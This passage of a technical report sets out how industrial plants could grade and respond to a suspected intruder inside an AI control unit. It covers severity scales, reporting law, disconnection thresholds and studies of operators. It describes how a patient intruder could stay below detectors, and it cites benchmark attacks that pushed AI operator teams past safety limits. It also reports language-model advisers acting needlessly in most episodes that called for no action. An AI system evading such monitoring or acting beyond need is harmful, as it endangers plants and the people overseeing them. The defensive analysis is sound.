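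CISA also has a scale for vulnerabilities that avoids some of this confusion by naming its levels after the response. CISA recommends fixing an "Attend" vulnerability sooner than the normal update schedule and an "Act" vulnerability as soon as possible. A plant can likewise define each of its severity levels by the action it triggers.

### Scales built for governments and the public

The US government grades incidents with the National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS). CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* list its eight factors:

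- the effect on services
- the effect on information
- how hard recovery will be
- where in the network the activity appeared
- what the intruder did
- who the intruder is
- how far other sectors depend on the victim
- the national effect if the victim lost all service

OSCE's *Cyber Incident Classification*, a report from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, explains the arithmetic. Each factor has a weight w and each answer a score s, and the result is a weighted average between 0 and 100:

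score = (w₁·s₁ + … + w₈·s₈) ÷ (w₁ + … + w₈)

The score then determines a priority level. A low incident is unlikely to affect public health, safety, national security or the economy, a medium one may affect them, and a high one is likely to have a demonstrable effect on them. "Severe" and "emergency" rank above high, and two baseline levels rank below low. According to a copy of the scale on GitHub, the level determines the urgency, the reporting requirements and the response offered to the victim. The copy also lists the numbers 50, 75 and 85 for low, medium and high, but these may be software labels rather than CISA's actual cut-offs.

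These levels are too broad for a control room. An intrusion that spoils a week's production at one plant may rate only "low" nationally. Averaging can also hide a high score on the most important factor. If all eight factors had equal weight, an intrusion that scored 100 for reaching a safety system and 20 on each of the others would score only 30 overall.

Two of the factors are still useful to a plant. The location scale puts operators' screens at level 5, PLCs at level 6 and safety systems at level 7, so it shows how close an intruder is to the equipment. The recoverability scale separates incidents with a predictable recovery time from those without one. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* recommends that organisations adapt the options and values to their own needs, and warns that its example settings are notional.

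A newer scale is specific to OT. Peterson (2026), in *Reducing OT Incident Impact Inflation*, describes a score that volunteers from the OT field assign to an incident, with the aim of publishing it within 12 hours. They rate three things from 1 to 10:

score = severity × reach × duration ÷ 100

The 2021 Colonial Pipeline incident in the US scores 3.9, and an incident at the Oldsmar waterworks in Florida scores 0.5. Because the formula multiplies its factors, one small factor keeps the score low. A compromised AI unit that wrecked a single reactor might rate 9 for severity, 1 for reach and 4 for duration, which gives 0.4. Peterson says the score is meant to help the public and the press keep small incidents in proportion, and is not for the company under attack.

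The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre rates incidents from 1 to 5 on factors such as the population affected and the financial impact, according to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). Peterson notes that the centre takes 30 days or more to rate an incident. All these scales depend on consequences that a control room is still trying to prevent.

### Legal thresholds for reporting

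Reporting laws set thresholds of their own, and their deadlines can start while the crew is still dealing with the process.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Organisations in 18 critical sectors | A "significant" incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that notice | Applies through national laws |
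| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A "serious" incident | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | Tied to the high-risk rules, postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of digital products | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | Early warning in 24 hours | Reporting duties apply since 11 September 2026 |
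| CIRCIA (US) | Covered companies in 16 critical sectors | A "substantial" incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 for a payment | Final rule awaiting publication |

Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption to the organisation's services, financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. An intrusion may therefore be reportable even if the plant disconnected the AI unit before it did any harm. The European Commission has set numerical thresholds for some digital services, such as cloud providers, but not for power plants, waterworks or factories, which rely on national rules and guidance.

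The AI Act classifies an incident by its actual outcome. The outcomes that count include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. A successful disconnection could keep an incident below this threshold. During the investigation, Article 73 bars the provider from altering the AI system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause until it has informed the authorities. This is another reason to copy the model and logs before anyone rebuilds the host.

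The Cyber Resilience Act applies to the supplier, so a supplier may have to report a flaw in its AI unit even if the plant has nothing to report. Manufacturers send these reports to a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Business Quarter, *EU cyber reporting rules enter force*, 2026).

The European Commission has also proposed changing the NIS2 process so that a single notification through ENISA would reach every relevant authority. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Regulation, Part I* (2026) notes that it is unclear how one portal would reconcile the different deadlines. On 21 October 2026, member states agreed their position on simplifying cyber reporting, but this does not yet change the law (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A separate set of NIS2 amendments would add a threshold of 1 MW of generating capacity for electricity producers. The Commission hopes for political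 agreement on these amendments by early 2027 (Karniyevich, *New EU Cybersecurity Package*, 2026).

MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the US CIRCIA rule was still under White House review on 11 November 2026. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). Its criteria for a substantial incident include serious effects on safety and significant operational disruption.

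An operator cannot use any of these thresholds to decide whether to disconnect the unit. The plant should record when staff first suspected an intrusion and have someone outside the control room check the legal deadlines.

### When acting is worth the cost

The decision to disconnect can start from a simple comparison. Let p be the probability that the unit is compromised, C the cost of acting and L the loss that acting would avert. The plant pays C whether or not there is an intruder, but it averts L only if there is one. On average, acting pays if p · L is greater than C, which means

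p > C ÷ L

The figures below are illustrative. A successful attack would cost 5,000,000, and narrowing the unit's range would avert half of that.

| Action | Cost | Loss averted | Worth doing if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the unit's range | 2,000 | 2,500,000 | 0.08% |
| Drop the AI unit | 20,000 | 5,000,000 | 0.4% |
| Stop the plant | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 20% |

Disconnecting the unit does so little harm compared with the possible loss that the plant should do it even when the alarm is probably false. If the plant waited until an intrusion seemed more likely than not, the probability would already be more than 100 times the threshold for disconnecting the unit.

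A single detector may still fall short of 0.4%. With one intrusion a year, only about 0.1% of the alarms from the detector in the earlier example would be genuine. Disconnecting the unit for each of its 1,050 false alarms a year would cost 21 million to avert a loss of 5 million. If the plant waits for two independent detectors to agree within five minutes, it gets about 21 false alarms a year, and the chance that an agreed alarm is genuine rises to about 4.5%. With one intrusion every ten years, it is about 0.5%, only just above the threshold. (These figures assume that the detectors miss nothing.)

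**A risky transfer raises the threshold.** Suppose the handover to the backup controller has a 2% chance of upsetting the process and forcing a shutdown. That adds 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 to the cost of dropping the unit and doubles the threshold to 0.8%. A 10% chance raises the threshold to 2.4%. A plant that has tested its bumpless transfer can therefore act on weaker evidence.

False alarms also cause less visible harm, including the unnecessary downtime that CISA warns about and a slower response by the crew to a real intrusion. These effects are hard to price, but a plant that leaves them out will set its threshold too low.

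Each threshold in the table applies to a choice between one action and doing nothing. To choose between two actions, the plant has to compare the extra cost with the extra loss averted. Dropping the unit costs 18,000 more than narrowing its range and averts another 2,500,000 in losses, so it is the better choice only if p is above 0.72%. If dropping the unit would avert 4,500,000 of the loss, also stopping the plant could save at most another 500,000, which is less than the shutdown costs. The 20% threshold therefore matters mainly when disconnection would not work, for example because the transfer has failed or the backup relies on a falsified sensor. Where people could be hurt, the plant should not use this calculation to delay a shutdown.

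Each plant needs its own figures. In the simulated chemical plant of Vyas and Mercangöz, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop when no agent intervened, at a total cost of $399,000 under assumed prices. That is about $22,000 a stop, far below the 1,000,000 used here. To estimate the possible loss, L, plants can use the first step of the method in Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Phase 1-4 Reference Document* (2023), in which a team ranks possible events to find those with the worst consequences. The team then works out which systems an attacker would need to cause them. The last step is to change the equipment or process, if possible, to remove the physical effect, which would also reduce L.

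The rule also leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence. Waiting 10 minutes for a file check adds very little risk if the process has five hours before it could reach a limit, but the check will finish too late to help if the process has only four minutes. The severity level must therefore depend on the time left as well as the evidence.

### A three-level scheme

OSCE recommends that guidance on classifying incidents state what triggers each class, who responds and what they do. The scheme below does this for an AI unit. It combines the designs, detection results and cost rule described so far, and nobody has tested it in a plant. It is based on three questions.

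**How strong is the evidence?** A flag from a process-based detector, for example, is one kind of evidence, and an unfamiliar machine contacting the unit's host is a second. Compromise is confirmed when an investigator finds it, or when the model file has a change that no recorded update explains.

A unit with authority to write to the process needs a faster response than one that only advises the operator.

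**How much time remains?** The plant is short of time if

time to the limit < decision time + switching time + actuator delay

The time to the limit is how long it would take to reach the limit if the unit immediately began giving the worst output its full permissions allow. The test shows whether a person could still take the next step in time if the current precautions failed.

| | Low | Medium | High |
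|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | One kind of evidence, or two kinds if the unit only advises | Two kinds if the unit can write, or confirmed compromise if it only advises | Confirmed compromise of a unit that can write, or signs that the intruder is reaching other machines |
| If short of time | Treat as medium | Treat as high | Already high |
| Automatic action | Watch and save detailed records. Narrow the unit's range if the flag persists or returns within an hour. | Move the unit to advisory mode by withdrawing its write permission. Put the loop on a trusted setpoint or the backup controller. | Disconnect at once. Hand over to the backup from a trusted valve position, hide the unit's advice and cut its network link. |
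| Operator's decision | None required, but may raise the level | Whether to disconnect fully while the checks continue | Whether the backup is coping or the process must slow down or stop |
| People notified | Security analyst on call | Also the operator, shift supervisor and process engineer | Also the site manager, supplier, affected neighbours and whoever handles legal reports |
| Move up when | A second kind of evidence appears or time becomes short | Checks confirm a compromise or time becomes short | – |
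| Move down when | The analyst finds an innocent cause, or the flag does not return within an hour and the setpoints are still close to their approved values | Checks of the model, host and link find nothing, and a named person signs | Staff have rebuilt and tested the unit, and a named person approves its return within a narrow range |

At low severity, the control system at first only monitors the unit, because a single flag is weak evidence of compromise. Narrowing the unit's allowed range after each of 1,050 false alarms would cost 2.1 million a year. At medium severity, a unit that had been controlling the process may still show recommendations for comparison, but the operator should not enter them, because that would let the intruder keep steering the process. If the unit only ever gave advice, its recommendations are removed from the operator's screen.

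Some processes are always short of time, as in the RISK testbeds, which typically had only seconds left at detection. On such a process, a single flag would count as medium, and the unit would lose its write permission about three times a day. Engineers can avoid this by permanently limiting the unit's range or speed enough that the process normally passes the time test. At every level, the control system still disconnects the unit if the process is about to become unrecoverable.

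The level can rise automatically, but a person has to approve any step down from medium or high. An automatic return after a waiting period, as in Elicha and Lopez's EAIRS system, would not suit an AI unit, because an hour without suspicious activity after disconnection is poor evidence that the intruder has gone.

The plant must also agree in advance who may make each decision. Seikrem (2026) describes a security programme covering more than 40 manufacturing sites, in which site managers kept responsibility for decisions about their own mill and the business area set the order of recovery if several mills were affected, so nobody had to negotiate decision rights during an incident. In Control Global's *OT cybersecurity* (2026), the control-system specialist Joe Weiss advises engineers and security staff to share one definition of an incident, so that they do not dismiss process anomalies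 as "maintenance noise".

A supplier may define low, medium and high differently. *Everyone Needs AIR* (2025), a proposal for reporting OT incidents, finds that some standards don't specify what a report should contain, so organisations decide this in their service contracts and exchange inconsistent information. A plant that reports a "medium" incident should therefore include its answers to the three questions.

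### Three cases

**A changed model in an advisory unit.** An AI unit recommends how much air to feed a boiler. Its model file no longer matches the recorded hash, and nobody has logged an update. The compromise counts as confirmed, but the unit cannot write to the boiler, so the level is medium. The unit's advice disappears from the operator's screen, and crew members review the air settings they recently entered. Security staff copy the model and arrange to cut the network link. If they find that the host has been contacting a PLC, the level rises to high and they cut the link immediately.

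An AI unit that writes setpoints is holding a heated tank at 70 °C when a CUSUM detector flags a small drift. The liquid spoils at 75 °C, and the unit's worst output would heat it by 0.25 °C a minute, so it would take 20 minutes to reach the limit. An operator needs 10 minutes to decide and the process takes 2 minutes to respond. That leaves 8 minutes to spare, so the severity level is low.

The flag returns 40 minutes later, so the control system restricts the unit to setpoints between 69 and 71 °C. The analyst then finds that an unfamiliar laptop has connected to the unit's host. This is a second kind of evidence, so the level rises to medium. The laptop turns out to belong to a contractor with a valid work order. A named engineer checks the model, host and link, then signs off on returning the unit to low.

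Suppose a process-based detector raises an alarm on the reactor from the earlier time budget, and the AI unit's output differs from that of an identical copy of its model. This evidence alone would make the severity medium. But the reactor would reach its limit in 240 seconds and a confirmed disconnection would take 272 seconds, so the severity is high and the control system disconnects the unit without waiting for the operator.

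### Intrusions that stay low for too long

A patient intruder can avoid producing strong evidence. Suppose the heated tank's unit may write any setpoint up to 80 °C, and an intruder raises the setpoint by 0.1 °C a day. Each step looks like an ordinary adjustment. The tank follows its setpoint, so a detector that compares the temperature with the steam flow would not raise an alarm. A severity scale based only on evidence or damage would stay at low, or show no incident, until the liquid spoiled on day 50.

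The remedy is to keep recalculating how long the worst output would take to spoil the liquid. At 72 °C, which the tank reaches on day 20, that would take 12 minutes, exactly the time needed for a person to decide and the process to respond. Above that temperature, a person could no longer intervene in time. If the unit's own setpoints caused the rise, the plant should count that as one kind of evidence. Under the scheme, the level then becomes medium, and the unit loses its write permission about 30 days before the liquid would have spoiled.

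The calculation has to use the unit's worst permitted output rather than the recent trend. At 0.1 °C a day, a tank at 72 °C appears to have 30 days left, but the intruder could raise the setpoint to 80 °C at any moment. The temperature should also come from a sensor that the unit's host cannot influence.

Grading by time has a drawback too. If the plant has a good reason to run the tank at 72.5 °C, this rule would keep removing the unit from control. Limiting how fast the unit can heat the tank solves the problem. If it can add only 0.1 °C a minute, a tank at 72.5 °C is still 25 minutes from its limit, which is enough time for a person to respond.

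Comparing each setpoint with a fixed, approved value also helps catch gradual changes. A setpoint that rose by 0.1 °C a day would be 2 °C above the approved value by day 20, but a comparison with the previous day's value would only ever show a change of 0.1 °C.

### Objections to risk matrices

The scheme resembles a risk matrix, a grid that rates each risk by combining a likelihood category with a consequence category. Louis Anthony Cox criticised such grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), and several of his objections apply here.

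Cox's first concern is that the categories are too coarse to separate very different risks. Suppose a matrix defines medium probability as 1% to 20% and medium loss as 100,000 to 1,000,000. A 1.1% chance of losing 110,000 has an expected loss of 1,210. A 19% chance of losing 990,000 has an expected loss of 188,100, about 155 times as much, yet both get the same rating. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

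A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. On the same grid, a 25% chance of losing 120,000 has high probability and medium loss, and many matrices would rate it high. A 0.9% chance of losing 10,000,000 has low probability and high loss, and might be rated medium. But the expected losses are 30,000 and 90,000, so the "medium" risk is three times as large. Cox showed that matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent events tend to be small and rare ones large, a pattern many plant operators would recognise.

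Numerical scores can also suggest false precision. If staff number the categories from 1 to 3 and multiply two ratings, a result of 6 looks like a measurement, although it only combines two judgements. Different people may rate the same event differently. The NCISS average and Peterson's score have a similar problem, because both turn judgements into a number.

Defenders of matrices reply that a crew with minutes to act cannot do a full risk analysis, and that a simple grid at least makes people discuss the same questions. Cox himself advised using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them, and did not call for abolishing them.

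Cox's objections matter most when an organisation uses a matrix to rank many risks and divide a budget among them. The three-level scheme only selects a response, so two very different intrusions can both be rated medium without harm if withdrawing write permission is right for both. The scheme also expresses time in seconds or minutes rather than as "short" or "long".

However, the evidence categories are still coarse, and the cost rule cannot fully correct them because it depends on how often intrusions happen, which few plants know. When two detectors agreed within five minutes, the probability of a real intrusion was about 4.5% at one intrusion a year and 0.5% at one in ten years. Both exceed the 0.4% threshold for dropping the unit, but if the transfer has a 2% chance of forcing a shutdown, the threshold rises to 0.8% and the lower probability no longer meets it. Engineers should therefore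 test each boundary with a range of intrusion rates and costs. If the decision changes within that range, improving the transfer may be more useful than refining the estimate.

Inconsistent grading is easier to check. A plant can ask several shifts to grade the same ten past alerts separately and compare the results. If the shifts disagree about an alert, the criteria need clearer wording before staff have to use them in a real intrusion.

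## Studies of operators: deciding under alarm

At medium and high severity, the three-level scheme leaves the operator at least one decision, such as whether to disconnect the AI unit fully or slow the process down. By then the operator may have spent months watching the unit do the work. Psychologists have studied people in that position since the 1980s, and a few laboratories have tested control-room operators in simulated cyberattacks.

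### Taking over from automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the tasks that engineers can specify and leaves the operator responsible for the abnormal conditions that they cannot specify, as Alhazmi (2026) summarises it in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*. On the heated tank, the AI unit would make hundreds of easy adjustments, so the operator would have little recent practice when they had to make a hard one.

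In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested people on a navigation task they shared with an expert system, an early kind of AI program. People who had left more of the deciding to the program understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after it failed. Endsley and Kiris attributed this effect, known as the out-of-the-loop problem, mainly to people switching from active thinking to passive watching. An advisory AI unit may therefore preserve more of an operator's understanding than one that writes setpoints, as long as the operator thinks about each recommendation before entering it.

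Operators often let an automated aid replace their own checks, a tendency called automation bias. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave participants a simulated flying task and an aid that was usually right. Participants with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and some followed its wrong instructions even though reliable instruments contradicted them. An intruder in an AI unit could exploit both errors. The operator might overlook a slowly changing setpoint because the unit reports nothing unusual, or enter 78 °C because the unit recommends it.

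False alarms can make operators less likely to respond. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found in 1995 that most participants responded to alarms about as often as they expected them to be true. In the earlier example, with one intrusion a year and an alarm raised when two detectors agreed within five minutes, only about 4.5% of alarms were genuine. Operators who behaved like those participants would ignore most of them. A control-room crew has more at stake than a laboratory volunteer and would probably respond more often, but it might not respond every time.

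### Operators in simulated cyberattacks

*Humans in incident response* (Nystad, 2020) describes a pilot study at the Halden control-room laboratory of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE). An attack disturbed the turbine pressure control of a simulated nuclear plant while the displayed pressure stayed frozen. The operator knew how a reactor normally behaves and noticed that something was wrong, but did not suspect an attack. The existing safety procedures were enough to bring the plant to a safe state. Once told that an attack was possible, the operator also began to doubt some other readings.

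In *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019) tested a two-operator crew on a full-scale simulator at Idaho National Laboratory. The crew faced two kinds of coolant leak, each once with true readings and twice with displays that falsely showed normal values. The core had enough cooling in every run, and the false displays did not significantly change the operators' ratings of their workload or performance. The crew noticed that some indicators did not fit, and in one scenario joked that "it could be a cyber-attack".

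The result is weaker than it looks, for three reasons. Adams (2019) adds, in slides with the same title, that the plant's own automation acted before the operators in some runs. The runs with true readings came first, when the operators were still having trouble finding the right panels, so those runs felt harder than they should have. The study also had only one crew, which was smaller than a normal shift. The most useful finding comes from the operators, who said they spent the first day trying to diagnose each problem, then went back to what they would do in a real plant, which was to follow the procedures and leave diagnosis until the plant was stable.

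A later IFE study, *The operator's role in cybersecurity* (Nystad, 2023), tested whether a warning helps. Eight nuclear operators each worked alone through four scenarios with faults that could have been technical or malicious. Before the last two, they received a warning of a possible cyber incident. Three operators raised a cyber concern, four times in total and only in runs with the warning. The operators' ratings of workload, understanding and confidence did not differ significantly between runs with and without it. The warning seems to have prompted a few operators to consider an attack without changing how able they felt to cope. Its effect is hard to separate from practice because it always came in the later runs. The warning also had no severity level.

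Interviews with 20 operators and managers from four crews in the United States and Sweden suggest why suspicion comes late. Crews would first assume a technical failure, and would consider other causes if unrelated systems failed together or a mouse pointer moved on its own. A compromised AI unit that raises a setpoint by 0.1 °C a day produces neither sign.

Five Norwegian air traffic controllers were even slower to suspect an attack in a tabletop exercise that Nystad describes in the same 2023 slides. In one scenario, the radar picture showed clearly wrong altitudes for three aircraft, but nobody suspected an intruder. The controllers suspected one only in the last scenario, when a message and an image from the intruders appeared on the screen. They then changed their plan and tried to enable the aircraft to land on their own.

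In these studies, operators usually noticed that something was wrong but mistook it for a fault. In a nuclear plant this mistake often does little harm, because the procedures deal with the state of the plant whatever caused it. The same mistake could do more harm with a compromised AI unit, since a procedure written for equipment faults may leave the unit in control throughout. A plant could fix this by adding an early step to its ordinary procedures in which operators withdraw the AI unit's write permission if the process deviates and nobody can explain why, so that they could stop an intruder without having to suspect one. This is an inference from how the crews worked, and no study has tested such a step.

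The published accounts of these studies contain ratings and comments but no decision times. The 180 seconds for confirmation in the earlier reactor example therefore remains an assumption, and each plant has to time its own crews.

### When confirmation adds judgement

Risk analysts assume that operators will sometimes fail to respond. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, lists typical planning values of 0.1 for the probability that an operator's response to an alarm fails and 0.01 for the failure of a control loop. If the disconnection switch is as reliable as an ordinary control loop, the chance that the AI unit stays in control when it should not depends heavily on the operator's role:

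| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Operator must confirm before the switch acts | 1 − 0.9 × 0.99 | 10.9% |
| Switch acts automatically | 0.01 | 1% |
| Switch acts automatically, operator steps in if it fails | 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.1% |

The operator is much more useful as a backup to the switch than as a condition for its operation. The last figure assumes that the two failures are independent, which would not be true if an intruder had falsified the screen that shows the operator whether the switch has worked.

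Confirmation can still pay for itself by preventing needless disconnections. In the earlier cost example, dropping the AI unit costs 20,000, a successful attack costs 5,000,000, and two detectors agree falsely about 21 times a year. Automatic disconnection would then waste 420,000 a year. An operator who recognises 80% of the false alarms would save 336,000 of that. If the same operator fails to act on one real intrusion in ten, the expected loss is 500,000 a year at one intrusion a year, but only 50,000 at one every ten years. Confirmation is worth having if intrusions come less often than about once every 18 months, provided the process can wait for it. (Operators who have grown used to false alarms may miss half the real ones. At one intrusion every ten years, the expected loss then rises to 250,000, and the case for confirmation becomes thin.)

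The 80% figure is doubtful because an operator can recognise a false alarm only with information the detectors lack, such as knowledge of a pump test or a recent change of feed, or a reading from an independent thermometer. An operator who sees only the detectors' scores has no basis for overruling them, so asking that operator to confirm the alarm only adds delay.

At low severity, the operator has nothing to confirm. The security analyst may still call to ask, for example, whether anyone is working on the tank, and the answer could settle the matter in a minute.

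The operator's knowledge matters most at medium severity. The unit has already lost its write permission, so the operator can take several minutes to compare the alarm with what is happening in the plant. A false alarm still takes the unit out of service, but the operator can shorten that time by judging the alarm correctly.

At high severity, the operator would have too little time to confirm the disconnection, or the evidence would already justify disconnecting the AI unit. The operator's remaining task is to keep the process safe under the backup controller. The simulator crews could stabilise a plant without knowing what had gone wrong.

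### What the screen must show

In the Halden pilot, the control room had little information about the state of its computers and networks. The operator also grew more doubtful of other readings, which shows that a cyber warning without further detail can do harm, because a crew that distrusts every instrument cannot run the plant. The warning needs to identify which readings are still reliable.

The display below is for the heated tank, just after the control system has disconnected a unit that writes setpoints. It is based on the studies and the alarm record in the section on alarms, but no experiment has tested it.

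| Question | Display |
|---|---|
| What was the AI unit doing? | Raised the setpoint from 70 to 78 °C at 14:02 |
| Who has control now? | Steam controller, still using the 78 °C setpoint. Valve is following its commands. |
| How much time is left? | 10 minutes to act. Liquid spoils in 12. |
| Which readings are reliable? | Independent thermometer: 72.0 °C. Main sensor: not yet checked. |
| What should the operator do? | Enter 70 °C from the printed table. Do not reconnect the unit. |

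The first line matters most to an operator who has not followed the unit's recent changes. Without the second, an operator could take "AI unit disconnected" to mean that the danger is over while the controller is still heating the tank towards 78 °C.

The times come from the alarm record. After a disconnection, the control system can calculate them from the current trend, because the unit can no longer change anything.

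None of this information should come from the AI unit's host. The setpoint history should come from the controller that received the values, because an intruder could edit the unit's own log.

### Keeping manual skill

Nuclear crews train mostly on predefined emergencies, each with its own procedure. Nystad warns in the 2020 slides that operators can go through a procedure passively. The slides contrast this training with exercises on unforeseen events, in which trainers coach the crew to interpret the situation and adapt what it knows. In short status meetings, meant to reduce uncertainty and stress, each member reports what they see and the crew agrees on its next goals. An intrusion through an AI unit is closer to an unforeseen event, because the symptoms depend on what the intruder does.

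Cyber scenarios are still fairly new to such training. *Preparedness Exercises for Cyber Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems* notes that petroleum industry drills used to cover safety incidents and now have to cover security incidents too. Idaho National Laboratory's *SECURED* combines real hardware with reactor simulators on personal computers for learning about cyber events. Operators at the plants whose crews Nystad interviewed for the 2023 slides had no cyber procedures of their own, and the slides recommend adding cyber scenarios to simulator training.

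On a calm day, the crew could withdraw the AI unit's write permission and run the process without it for a shift, which would exercise both their manual skills and the switch. They could also use a simulator to practise for events that would be unsafe to stage in the real plant, such as a falsified reading or a failed transfer. Some of the simulated problems should be ordinary faults, or the crew will learn to blame the AI unit for everything. The security analyst should take part by telephone, because Nystad found that control rooms and security centres lack a common language, and that control rooms focus on safety while security centres focus on security.

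Each drill also produces the decision times that the published studies lack, and engineers can use them in the time budget. The interval between drills can be based on the results, and should be shortened if crews get slower from one drill to the next.

With an advisory unit, it may also help if the operator routinely chooses a setpoint before seeing the recommendation. This would keep the operator thinking actively, and a growing gap between the two values might reveal that the unit is drifting or that someone has tampered with it.

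### AI assistants as a second adviser

An operator who has lost one AI unit might get help from another. In a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman plant, Alhazmi placed a reasoning model (a language model that works through intermediate steps before answering) above the basic controllers. The model could change setpoints within limits, switch on prepared protective controls, start a prepared procedure, do nothing or order a shutdown. Software checked each proposal before applying it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, set to high reasoning effort, kept the plant within its hard limits in all 39 test episodes, compared with 24 under basic control.

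The gap of 15 episodes comes from the choice of tests. Alhazmi selected five scenarios because basic control always failed in them, and ran each three times. A conventional controller designed for this plant also succeeded in all 39 episodes, and so did a simple table of rules that reacted to alarms. The model's advantage was in diagnosis. It identified the cause in all 15 of the difficult episodes, while the rule table managed 2. (An answer counted as correct if the model gave it at any point in the episode, even if it gave others as well.)

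The model worked from a summary of the plant's state instead of raw readings. The summary listed:

- active alarms and their age
- the margin to each limit and the time left before the process would reach it
- trends, saturated valves and measurements that contradicted each other
- a forecast of what would happen if nobody acted
- the results of the model's earlier actions

When the summary gave the target and the measured product composition but not the gap between them, the model left one composition 13.6 percentage points off target in all three runs. Adding one line that stated the gap cut the error to 0.2 points. People may notice such a gap more easily than the model did, but designers of operator screens could run the same kind of test.

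At low effort, the same model failed once in 39 episodes. It blamed a sticking valve for an imbalance in the raw materials, and a vessel's level reached its shutdown limit after 11.6 hours. At high effort, it found the right cause and kept the plant running. One pair of runs is too few to show how much effort matters in general. Across all the models tested, the assistants also acted in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no action. This did harm in only one episode, but an adviser that so often recommends needless changes would use up an operator's attention and probably their trust.

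The software would also be too slow for the example reactor at 185 °C, where the whole decision has to take less than 148 seconds. Each accepted action took effect after a fixed delay of 3 minutes, so even the first would come too late, and the software then waited at least 15 minutes before consulting the model again.

The OperAItor experiments support the same conclusion. When Vyas and Mercangöz let agents make one decision for each new event and checked their proposals, three of the four language models cut plant stops from 18 to between 5 and 8. Without checks, the smallest model had 13 stops. Fixed rules about evidence and permissions cut that to 7, but a review by a second copy of the same model raised it to 15. In another set of runs, an unchecked agent responded to a leaking drum by lowering the drum's target level. This drained it faster, and the plant stopped after about 23 minutes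 instead of 46.

Average decision times in OperAItor ranged from 8 to 405 seconds, and the simulation paused the plant while the agents worked. The fastest fault stopped the plant 6.9 minutes (414 seconds) after it began. In a running plant, the slowest agent would have had 9 seconds to spare, less the time needed to detect the fault. Each combination of model, check and scenario ran only once.

Neither assistant could have alerted the operator to an intruder. Alhazmi's model was limited to 12 diagnoses, which included a sensor fault and a stuck valve but not an attack, and the OperAItor agents used a catalogue of faults. Both would have misdiagnosed an attack as a fault, as the crews in the simulators did. An assistant meant to help with a compromised AI unit would need attacks among its possible diagnoses, along with evidence from file checks and network monitors.

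A more basic problem is that the assistant may be compromised too. If it reads the same falsified sensor as the AI unit, it will calculate that an overheating tank is well within its safety limit. If it runs on the same host, an intruder can change its advice directly, and an operator who would have questioned one AI system may believe two that agree. Attackers can also target the assistant itself. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that sustained attacks sometimes caused teams of AI operators to exceed a safety limit in a simulated nuclear control room. The assistant should therefore have its own host and sensors and no means of writing to the process. Without that separation, its agreement with the AI unit should not count as a second kind of evidence on the severity scale.

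Both experiments let the AI act on its own, and Alhazmi did not compare it with human operators. No one has yet tested whether an assistant's advice would improve a crew's decisions or increase their automation bias.

### An experiment on the severity levels

No known study tests low, medium and high severity levels for a compromised AI unit. The Halden study of eight operators comes closest, but it used a warning without severity levels and scenarios without an AI unit.

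A proper test would put licensed crews on a full-scope simulator with an AI unit that writes setpoints. One group would get no cyber warning, another would get a plain warning, and a third would get a warning with a severity level and the action for each level. All three would face the same mixture of tampered models, falsified shared sensors, ordinary faults and false alarms. The severity level should be wrong in some runs, because a crew might dismiss a real intrusion if it is graded low but investigate it if it has no grade. The researchers would measure how long each crew took to act, whether the process stayed within its limits, how often the crew disconnected a healthy unit, and whether it stopped trusting good instruments. They should also vary the time available from a minute to an hour, and compare confirmation before disconnecting the unit with review afterwards.

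A study comparing plain and graded warnings would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose 60% of crews act in time with a plain warning and 80% with a graded one. If each crew ran one scenario, the study would need about 80 crews in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few laboratories could recruit that many. Having each crew run several scenarios in random order would reduce the number, but crews that had already met one intrusion would be quicker to suspect the next.

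## Real plants: AI controllers in service and intrusions that forced isolation

Nobody has tested crews on a compromised AI unit, and nobody is known to have published a confirmed case of one in a plant's control loop. The closest cases come from two groups of plants. In the first, AI controllers have run real equipment for months or years, so engineers had to build a way to return to conventional control. In the second, intruders broke into plants that had no known AI in the loop, and staff had to cope with the loss of networks or controllers.

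### A distillation column in Japan

The longest known public record of an AI unit moving valves in a chemical plant comes from ENEOS Materials in Yokkaichi, Japan. The unit runs a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The automation supplier Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error, on a simulator of the column. For six months, operators reviewed the program's recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted, before the program began to move the valves itself.

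The AI controls those two valves within fixed rules, and the control system's alarms and interlocks stay active. Plant staff interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* say that the current model works within 5% of the target level. If something goes wrong, they can stop the AI and return to normal operation through the distributed control system (DCS).

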